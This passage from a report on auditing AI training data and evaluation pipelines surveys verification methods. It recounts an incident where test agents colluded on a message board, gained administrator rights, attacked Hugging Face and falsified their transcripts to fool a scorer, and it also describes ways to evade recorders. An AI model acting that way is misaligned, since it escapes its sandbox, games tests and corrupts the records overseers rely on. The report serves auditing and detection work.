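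The limit is an upper bound, so a high value is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that data was skipped. For GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, the bound separated honest segments from ones in which the researchers had skipped just 5 percent of the data. For a smaller model with 70 million parameters, the bound was too loose to be very useful.

### Re-running selected segments

The strongest check is to repeat a segment from its starting checkpoint, as in Shavit's scheme. Choi and colleagues adopt a version that measures the discrepancy relative to how far the weights moved:

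‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ ÷ ½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖) < ε

Wᵢ₋₁ and Wᵢ are the reported checkpoints, Ŵᵢ is the result of the repetition, and ‖ ‖ is the distance between two sets of weights. Raising the tolerance ε reduces false alarms but leaves more cheating undetected.

Because re-running training takes a lot of compute, the Verifier mostly re-runs segments that look suspicious, such as those with an unusually large change in the weights or a sudden jump in validation error. It should also re-run a few at random, because if a developer added data to every segment, all of them would show larger changes and none would stand out.

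### Results on GPT-2

For the main experiments, Choi and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which divided the run into 18 segments of about 490 million tokens each.

The new tests take 1.3 percent as much computing as the training itself when run on 1 percent of the data. The Verifier computes four errors for each sampled example, and each takes about a third of the computing of a training update (4 × 0.01 × ⅓). The 1.3 percent excludes re-running, and repeating one of the 18 segments would add about 5.6 percent.

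The researchers then simulated a dishonest developer. In one attack, they added undeclared data to a single segment, either 50 percent more text from the same source (about 246 million tokens) or 5 percent more from a collection of computer code (about 25 million). The memorization test did not detect the additions, because it can only check examples the Verifier knows about. But the change in the weights was suspiciously large for that segment, and re-running it gave weights clearly different from those reported. The results held across four random seeds.

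They also spliced two runs together, switching from one to the other after the ninth checkpoint. The weights jumped at the switch, and the later checkpoints showed no sign of having memorized data from the earlier segments. Someone cheating can hide the jump by inserting blends of the two models as intermediate checkpoints, and with care can also keep the validation error smooth. The blends still failed the memorization test because they didn't come from training.

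This last result could cause trouble for honest developers who merge models, because a merged model is also a blend that no single stretch of training produced. The Olmo 3 team, for example, merged the weights from two parallel runs. The transcript would have to declare the merge, and the Verifier could then check it by repeating the arithmetic.

Choi and colleagues leave the choice of several thresholds to future work, so the experiments do not give an overall rate of missed cheating or false alarms. They also list attacks that would probably succeed. A modest amount of data added to a few segments would go unnoticed, so the method cannot detect copyright violations or backdoors (hidden behaviours that a rare input triggers). A developer might also hide a large change in the weights by secretly using a lower learning rate for a while.

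The method does not apply to reinforcement learning, because the data do not exist beforehand. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) describes a partial substitute for small reinforcement learning experiments. The researchers recorded every action, state and reward in a chain of hashes, and a verifier then repeated each action in the simulated environment and checked that the results matched exactly. A match shows that nobody altered the record afterwards and that the environment responds as recorded. According to the paper, it does not show that the logger was honest or that the claimed training procedure produced the record.

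Confidentiality is another obstacle, because the Verifier needs the training data, the weights and the code. Choi and colleagues, like Shavit, suggest doing the checks on a cluster that both sides trust. The Verifier also needs hardware that can repeat a segment, which could be impractical if the developer uses its own specialized chips. One suggestion is for the developer to repeat a disputed segment itself with more frequent checkpoints, and for the Verifier to keep narrowing the dispute until the remaining part is small enough for it to re-run.

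### What an access record adds

A transcript contains only the data that the developer chose to declare. The Verifier can find out that something is wrong with a segment by re-running it, but cannot directly learn what the extra data was, and may never pick the right segment. An access record from an independent recorder can identify both the extra data and the segment to re-run.

Suppose the record shows that the training program opened an unlisted file between steps 9,000 and 10,000 of the GPT-2 run. The Verifier then knows to re-run the tenth segment. It can also apply the memorization test to the file's contents, which it couldn't do before it knew the file existed. If memorization of the file's text rises sharply during that segment and not before, the developer will find it hard to argue that the program opened the file by accident. If it doesn't rise, the file may have been harmless,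 or its effect may have been too small to measure.

The transcript also helps to interpret the record. A storage log doesn't show whether a program discarded a text or used it to change the weights, but the subtraction test and re-running can. Neither method helps much in detecting false labels, because a re-run on mislabelled data still succeeds.

### Re-running with no tolerance

Small additions to the data go undetected because the comparison has to tolerate hardware noise. Computers round the result almost every time they add two numbers, so a long sum can differ slightly if a chip adds the numbers in another order. If the developer and the Verifier could make their arithmetic identical, the tolerance could be zero, and even one extra sentence in a batch would normally change the result.

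In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) claim to have done this for an entire pretraining run. Their company, Gensyn, trained a 1.61-billion-parameter model with software that adds numbers in a fixed order on every kind of chip, including ordinary processors and graphics chips from NVIDIA and Apple. The order of the data depends only on the random seed and the dataset's manifests, so one machine can reconstruct the batches that a whole cluster processed. Anyone can download a checkpoint and repeat a step. Since no single computer could feasibly repeat the whole run, Gensyn wants many volunteers to check individual steps. The evidence so far comes from Gensyn itself. A developer that keeps its data secret could not use volunteers.

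In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) studied exact re-running when a customer pays someone else to fine-tune a model. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The provider commits to a hash for every step and saves regular checkpoints. The auditor waits until the provider has sealed this record, then chooses steps at random, restores the nearest earlier checkpoint and repeats the training from there. The researchers repeated 2,100 steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and all of them matched exactly.

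In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model, the researchers falsified two reports and skipped one update in a run of 100 steps. The auditor picked ten steps at random to check and rejected the run at the eighth, where the provider had reported that the weights did not change. The audit took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for training. All 29 full audits of an honest run on a smaller model passed.

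The auditor still has to pick a bad step to check. With ten random checks in a 200-step run, the chance of picking a bad step is 5 percent if there is only one, and about 41 percent if there are ten. Xia and colleagues tried to improve the odds by favouring steps with unusual errors or weight changes. When they had quadrupled the learning rate on five of 200 steps, the auditor needed 19 checks for a 90 percent chance of picking a bad one, compared with 74 random checks. But when they had skipped five updates, the auditor needed 92 checks in two of three runs, which is worse than checking at random. They calculated these numbers using the locations of the bad steps, which a real auditor would not know.

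For checking claims about data, reads of unlisted files might be a better guide than the figures Xia and colleagues rely on. The provider writes those figures and could smooth them, whereas someone else can record which files were accessed.

Exactness made the provider's training steps take 13.4 to 49.9 percent longer for the 7-billion-parameter model, depending on sequence length. Forcing the chips to add in a fixed order accounted for nearly all of the slowdown, and keeping the record accounted for less than 1 percent. Unlike Gensyn's software, this system also requires the auditor to have the same type of chip and the same software as the provider.

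### Attested pipelines

Instead of repeating the training, an auditor could rely on attestation by the hardware that ran it. This usually involves a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including its administrators. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains that this kind of attestation links an output to a program and its input. It does not ensure that the input is true, so it offers no protection against false labels.

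*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) applies this to the whole life of a model. A monitoring program hashes everything that enters and leaves each stage. At the end of a stage, it writes a record of the inputs, outputs, software and settings, and signs it with a key that the protected area generated. Each record includes the hashes of the records for its inputs, and every record goes into a tamper-evident log. An auditor can then trace the released weights back through fine-tuning and training to the original datasets.

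If every input to the protected area goes through the monitoring program, the chain could support a claim that the developer did not use certain data, which sampling segments can never fully do. The auditor would still have to read the training code to check that it does not fetch data by another route.

Spoczynski and colleagues, who work at Intel, built a prototype on Intel's protected environment. They fine-tuned BERT (an older language model) and a model that ranks search results. Training took up to 8 percent longer in tests they call preliminary. They also cite a separate fine-tuning system with an overhead below 10 percent for models such as Llama 2. They do not report how often Atlas would catch or miss an attempted deception.

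A frontier training run differs from these tests in two ways. Most of its computation happens on GPUs, and Atlas secures data transfers between the CPU and GPU but not yet the computation on the GPU. It also runs across thousands of machines, and Atlas lists support for multiple protected environments working together as future work.

Atlas also excludes physical attacks on the hardware and attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing. This is reasonable when a customer wants protection from a dishonest cloud employee, but it is a serious gap when the suspect is a developer that owns the building, because the developer can open any machine and has months to experiment on it. An auditor would need seals, cameras or inspections in addition to the signatures.

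### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a calculation was correct without revealing its private inputs. In principle, a developer could publish one short proof that training on data with a certain hash produced weights with a certain hash. The auditor could check the proof without seeing the data or the weights and without trusting any hardware. The chance that a false proof passes is negligible if the cryptography is sound and the proof covers every step.

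The difficulty is the cost of producing the proof. Liang and colleagues collected figures from earlier systems, which ran on different hardware:

| System | Model | Parameters | Time to produce the proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| zkPoT | Logistic regression | 1,000 | 10 minutes, plus about an hour of preparation |
| Confidential-DPproof | Logistic regression | 41,000 | 100 hours |
| ZKAudit | MobileNet v2, an image model | 3.5 million | 5.5 minutes per training step |
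| Kaizen | VGG-11, an image model | 10.1 million | 15 minutes per training step |

At Kaizen's speed, proving the 18,000 steps of the GPT-2 run would take about six months, even if each step were no harder to prove for a model 12 times larger. But an auditor can verify one of Kaizen's proofs in 0.13 seconds.

Fine-tuning is more promising because methods like LoRA change far fewer weights. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), each step took about 17 or 31 seconds to prove on average, depending on how many weights the method trained, and a laptop checked the final proof in about 0.18 seconds. At the faster rate, a run of 10,000 steps with 2,048 tokens each, or about 20 million tokens in total, would take about 47 hours to prove. A single machine would need about 52 years to prove training on the 200 billion tokens of fine-tuning data in the Metis project.

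Liang and colleagues report on much larger models, with up to 13 billion parameters, but their system lets a developer prove only what error a model makes on a given text, not how the model was trained or on what data. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the text. For the 13-billion-parameter model, Liang and colleagues estimate a proving time of 131 seconds, based on separate measurements of the main operations.

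### Membership inference

When no trustworthy record of training exists, an auditor can still examine the finished model using membership inference, which tries to determine whether a particular text was in the training data from how the model responds to it. In the simplest version, the auditor measures the model's error on the text and treats an unusually low error as a sign that the model was trained on it. This works on a model of any size if the auditor can obtain the probabilities the model assigns to each token. If the developer will not allow that, Liang and colleagues' proof could supply the error on a chosen text without revealing the weights.

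A text can also have a low error because it is simple or formulaic, or because other documents in the training data quote it. The auditor therefore has to compare it with similar texts that the model certainly did not train on, and these are hard to find. The model cannot have trained on articles published after its training ended, but they cover new events and use new names, so it may do worse on them for that reason alone. The validation set in Choi and colleagues' protocol avoids this problem because a random shuffle selects it from the same dataset as the training data, but it is available only if the developer planned for an audit.

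The error rate depends on the model, the kind of text and how many times the text appeared in training, so the auditor has to measure it for each audit. Even a fairly low error rate can mislead the auditor if the developer used few of the tested texts. For example, a test might wrongly flag 1 percent of unseen texts and catch half of those that were in the training data. If the auditor tests 10,000 articles and the developer used 50 of them, the test will flag about 25 correctly and 100 wrongly. Combining evidence from many of one publisher's articles would show more reliably whether the developer used the publisher's archive than whether it used any single article.

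Choi and colleagues found that memorization of a segment was strongest immediately after training on it and then declined. Text from early in a long run may therefore leave little trace in the finished model, so a negative test result is weak evidence that the text was not used. An auditor would have a better chance of detecting it in saved checkpoints, and an access record could help identify which ones to test.

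| Method | Largest demonstration | Cost | Errors | Main gap for data claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memorization tests and approximate re-running | 124 million parameters for the main experiments; some tests up to 1 billion | 1.3% of training, plus re-running | No overall rate; small additions escape | Reinforcement learning and small datasets |
| Exact re-running | 1.61 billion in pretraining, by Gensyn's account; 14 billion in fine-tuning | Training 13–50% slower for a 7-billion-parameter model | 95% chance of missing one bad step in 200 with ten checks; no false alarms in 29 honest audits | Steps that nobody checks |
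| Attested pipeline (Atlas) | Fine-tuning of small models | Up to 8% in preliminary tests | Not reported | GPUs, large clusters and physical attacks |
| Zero-knowledge proof of full training | 10.1 million parameters | About 15 minutes per step | Negligible chance that a false proof passes | Far too slow for large models |
| Membership inference | Any model that reveals token probabilities | A few queries per text | Varies; the auditor has to measure it | Weak evidence that data was not used |

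## Auditing evaluation pipelines

Developers publish test scores as evidence of what a finished model can do. A high score is poor evidence if the model saw the questions during training or looked up the answers during the test, so an auditor may also need an access record of the evaluation pipeline.

The same recorders work for evaluation pipelines, but test sets are too small for an auditor to detect copying from the total data volume. A program can copy five hundred short questions and their answers, about a megabyte, in a hundredth of a second, so the auditor has to explain every access to the test files. This is feasible because few programs need those files, and a harness can load the whole set once per test, whereas a training program reads its shards for weeks.

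The model may also read and write data itself. In many tests it works as an agent, running commands, opening files and sending network requests to complete a task. The record then contains accesses that no engineer programmed.

### Did test items reach the training store?

To check whether test questions got into the training data, the auditor needs a log of every program that opened the test files and a record of what those programs wrote. The auditor also has to search the training shards for the questions, because a copy could have come from somewhere else, such as a web page.

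No such log is public for FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research organization Epoch AI. In early 2025, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and owned them. OpenAI had the problem statements and their solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems in a planned holdout set. Many contributors had not known that an AI company was sponsoring the work.

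The disclosure showed who had access to the problems, but not what OpenAI did with them. In the discussion of *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Epoch cited a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train on the problems. OpenAI has also denied using them to guide the development of its o1 and o3 models. Neither statement came with an access record.

An agreement not to train on a test still allows other uses of it. A developer could score 50 checkpoints on the test and release the best one, which would inflate the score even if no test questions were in the training data. To detect this, the auditor would need a log of every test run and every read of the problem files since Epoch delivered them.

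If a model does much better on problems whose solutions the developer has than on equally hard holdout problems, it has probably benefited from the solutions. But a small holdout set can reveal only large effects. If a model's true success rate is 25 percent on both 250 ordinary problems and 50 holdout problems, the difference between its two scores has a standard error of about 6.7 percentage points, so only a gap of more than about 13 points could be distinguished from chance. Epoch was also still finalizing its holdout set when it made the disclosure, and bruce, in *bruce's shortform*, warned readers not to assume that this safeguard already existed.

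SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real bugs in 12 open-source Python projects. Its 500 problems and their original fixes were public from the start. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) investigated contamination by testing what models could recite. For each problem, GPT-5 had the official fix and questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview over 15 turns, trying different ways to draw out details. A judge model rated how much each answer revealed. In the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given away too much.

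All three models reproduced the official fix or exact details from the problem description for some problems. Gemini did this once when given only the problem's ID. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of these, the tests required a parameter that the description did not mention, and the model's reasoning referred to the software release that introduced it.

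These results are good evidence that the models had seen some of the material, but they don't show where. A model could have learned a fix from the project's own code even if its developer had excluded the benchmark's files. OpenAI doesn't say how many problems were contaminated, and a model that cannot recite a fix may still have trained on it. OpenAI could have searched its own model's training data and traced any matches to their source files, but it reports no such search.

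OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder cases. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that the pass rate of leading models on the public part of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI has since audited SWE-bench Pro too. Without access records, outsiders cannot easily tell how much of such a rise comes from better models and how much from exposure to the problems.

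### Did the developer keep the questions?

When an outside evaluator tests a model over the internet, every question reaches the developer's servers as a prompt. The evaluator can keep the answers secret by doing the scoring itself, but it can't hide the questions. A developer that kept the questions could pay experts to solve them, or have its own model answer each one many times and train on the most common answer. Epoch's disclosure does not cover what OpenAI keeps when Epoch sends problems to OpenAI's models.

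A prompt can end up in a request log, a store for investigating misuse, a crash report or a backup. The auditor needs a record of what the serving machines wrote during the test, who later read those files, and when the developer deleted them. An inventory of stored files after the deletion date can reveal surviving copies. The service usually stores a prompt together with other text, so the auditor has to search for the prompt's wording instead of its hash.

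Marking questions makes this search easier. OpenAI's audit recommends strict use of canary strings, which are unique pieces of text that benchmark authors put in their files so that developers can filter those files out of training data. A private evaluator can similarly invent a different name for each developer and use it in a few of that developer's test questions. If the name later appears in a training shard, the evaluator knows which developer's test it came from. Even if the name does not appear, the developer may have kept the questions or removed the name from them.

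Alternatively, the evaluator can run the model on machines it controls, so that the questions never reach the developer. The developer must then trust the evaluator with the weights, which are worth far more than the questions.

### Did the model fetch answers during the test?

To answer this question, the auditor needs a log of the files the model opened and the network connections it made. Evaluators usually keep a transcript of an agent's actions and their results, often with its reasoning. An incident in July 2026 showed that transcripts can be useful but are not enough.

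OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark in which an agent must retrieve a secret string to prove it has broken into a target program. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

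The investigators had a copy of the message board with 1.2 million entries, mostly file fragments. They also had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. By tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them, they could reconstruct how the agents shared ways to cheat, assigned one another work and joined the attack.

The investigators also used the message board to check whether the transcripts were complete. OpenAI had first provided about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators took 15 messages about the attack and could match only three to agents in that set. OpenAI repeated the check with more messages and estimated that the set covered roughly 30 percent of the activity. It then provided 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to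 a specific action and another six to an agent, but could not trace the remaining one. Even so, up to about 5 percent of all messages could plausibly have come from agents outside the set.

The larger set changed the findings by revealing that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, so that a command or its output did not match what had happened. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent. The changes seemed aimed at the automatic scorer rather than at people. The cases were small, obvious tests, but the investigators could have missed subtler ones. If an agent can interfere with the program that produces its transcript, the auditor needs a second record that the agent cannot alter.

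The investigators could not see everything:

- **Missing activity.** Many transcripts lacked some actions or ended early, so the set captured a bit over 90 percent of the activity on the board. Some agents also communicated through other services.
- **Possible edits.** OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. Agents had gained administrator rights over the system that ran it by the day before, so METR could not rule out changes.
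- **Times.** The transcripts gave no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In tests the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours.
- **Access.** They could not run the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems directly. OpenAI also limited the investigation to 26 June through 13 July and could redact non-public information from the report.
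- **Analysis.** The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. It made several errors, and agents running the same model had taken part in the attack.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside investigators of such incidents to be able to run the models and analyse their training data.

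Whether the agents were looking for answers is still disputed. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions, recovered from logs of a sandbox the agents had used. Hugging Face concluded that the attack was an attempt to steal the test solutions. METR, which could also read the agents' reasoning, concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Agents on the board had already found a way to produce the secret strings within hours of the board's creation. A record of actions alone may therefore show that a model accessed something forbidden without showing why. The forbidden access is a serious problem for the test result whatever the motive.

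Better records would not necessarily have stopped the attack. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes an alert on 27 June that led staff to an earlier ExploitGym run, in which agents were already using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to be stopped. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over the internal service hosting the board. The responders shut the service down and preserved its storage, but cyber evaluations resumed two days later. The service's access logs would also have been hard to interpret, because many jobs shared one account until OpenAI removed it from new jobs after the July discovery.

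### Recording an agent's file access with Agent-Warden

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a recorder that follows an agent's influence from one program or file to the next. The recorder uses eBPF, so it does not depend on the agent's transcript.

Agent-Warden first marks the agent's process. Any process that the agent starts inherits the mark, and so does any file that a marked process writes. If an unrelated program then reads a marked file, it becomes marked too. When a marked process ends, the recorder also marks the process that started it. For each event that carries influence from *u* to *v*, the rule is:

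m(v) ← m(v) OR m(u)

Here m is 1 for a marked process or file and 0 for an unmarked one. Refused reads and writes do not spread the mark.

In the main test, an agent's script wrote a temporary file and renamed it, and an unrelated program later read it. Langfuse, a tool that logs events inside an AI application, recorded the agent's part but not the later read. Each of Agent-Warden's two versions reconstructed the whole chain in all 30 runs on each of two types of machine. In a stress test with repeated bursts of file activity, Agent-Warden slowed the work by 0.2 to 3.5 percent.

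The test used a scenario that the researchers designed in advance, in which nobody tried to evade the recorder. They report no measurements of event loss. Marks can also spread too far. The recorder marks a parent process even if the parent used nothing from its child, so a mark does not prove that data passed from one program to another.

Cui and colleagues assume that the kernel, the hardware and the program that loads the recorder are trustworthy, and that the agent has no kernel-level privileges. These assumptions could fail. In the July incident, agents gained administrator rights on the virtual machine around their sandbox, so a recorder inside that machine would no longer have been reliable. Agent-Warden also does not record network connections, memory-mapped reads or io_uring requests, so it would have missed messages that agents sent through a network service. An evaluator who uses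 Agent-Warden should also record network traffic from a separate machine.

### Did the grader read only its declared inputs?

A developer might say that its grader, the program or model that scores answers, received only the tested model's final answers and not its hidden reasoning. If this is false, the model might have earned points for persuasive reasoning instead of a correct answer. If the developer also uses the scores in training, the model could learn to write reasoning that raises its score, which would make the reasoning less useful to people who monitor it.

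A kernel recorder can show that the grader opened a results file, but not which parts it used. The harness should therefore save answers and reasoning in separate files, and the grader's account should not be able to read the reasoning file. If the grader is a model, the harness should send each request through a gateway that logs a hash of the exact text. The auditor can then rebuild the request from the declared instructions, question, final answer and answer key, and hash the result. If the two hashes match, the request contained nothing else.

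Data volume is useful for this check, though not for checking the test set as a whole. If the declared inputs total about 1,000 tokens and the reasoning 10,000, including the reasoning makes a request about 11 times as long as it should be. The auditor could notice this even in encrypted traffic.

Agents working on the ExploitGym benchmark concluded from its paper that a scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the secret string. METR's understanding is that OpenAI never implemented this check, so an agent could have passed by submitting a string it had obtained improperly. A log of the scorer's inputs would have shown an auditor whether it read any transcripts, but METR cites no such log.

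### An access plan for 500 private questions

Suppose an outside evaluator has written 500 private questions with short answers and wants to test a developer's model over the internet, giving it four attempts at each question. The model can use files and run commands in an isolated workspace, but it has no internet access. Before the first test, the evaluator gives the auditor hashes of the questions and the answer key, so that nobody can replace either without being noticed.

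| Data | Where it is stored | Who may read it | What the log contains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions | An encrypted store at the evaluator | The harness, or two named employees acting together | Every open and copy, with time, account and program |
| Answer key | A separate encrypted store at the evaluator | The grader, or the same two employees acting together | Every open and copy, with time, account and program |
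| Prompts | The developer's serving machines, for up to 14 days | The model server and named staff who investigate misuse | Every write to disk, later read and deletion |
| Workspace files | An isolated machine at the evaluator | The model and the harness | Files opened and connections attempted, with the network log kept on another machine |
| Grading requests | The evaluator's grading machine | The grader | A hash and the length of each request |

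With four attempts at each of 500 questions, the log should contain exactly 2,000 completed attempts and 2,000 grading requests. An attempt may involve several calls to the model, so each call needs an attempt number. If the log contains 2,003 grading requests, the evaluator has to show that three were retries. The pipeline should open the question file and the answer key once each.

The evaluator puts plausible but wrong answers in the key for 20 of the questions and doesn't score those questions. If a model not influenced by the key would give each planted answer 1 percent of the time, the chance of three or more matches in one pass through the questions is about one in 1,000. Three matches would therefore suggest that the model, or someone who trained it, had access to the key. Another 20 questions contain names invented for this developer, and the auditor searches the training store for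 those names and for the text of all 500 questions.

The evaluator and developer agree in advance that any of the following is a breach:

- a person or program not listed in the table reads a question or the key;
- any question appears in the training store, even once;
- a prompt is still in storage on day 15, including in a backup;
- the model connects to any outside address or opens a file outside its workspace;
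- a grading request does not match its declared inputs.

The evaluator reports blocked connections, even though they are not breaches. If the log has a gap while a store was unlocked, the evaluator treats the gap as a possible leak and publishes the score with a warning. A gap does not prove a breach, but copying the test set takes a hundredth of a second, so it could have been copied during even a short gap.

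After a breach, the test stops until someone outside the evaluation team has reviewed it. The on-call staff at OpenAI did not require this in June. The evaluator then retires every question that may have leaked. To avoid losing all 500 at once, it could use them in five batches of 100, each with four of the wrong-key questions. Each batch would give a less precise score than the full set. For a model that solves about half the questions, the standard error rises from about 2.3 percentage points with all 480 scored questions to 5.1 with the 96 in one batch.

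The log does not cover the question writers, who may remember the questions or have drafts at home. They can sign confidentiality agreements and hand over their drafts, but the auditor has to take their word that no copies remain. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state the conditions under which they remain valid. Here, the finding would stop being valid if the developer changed how it stores prompts or gave another team access to them.
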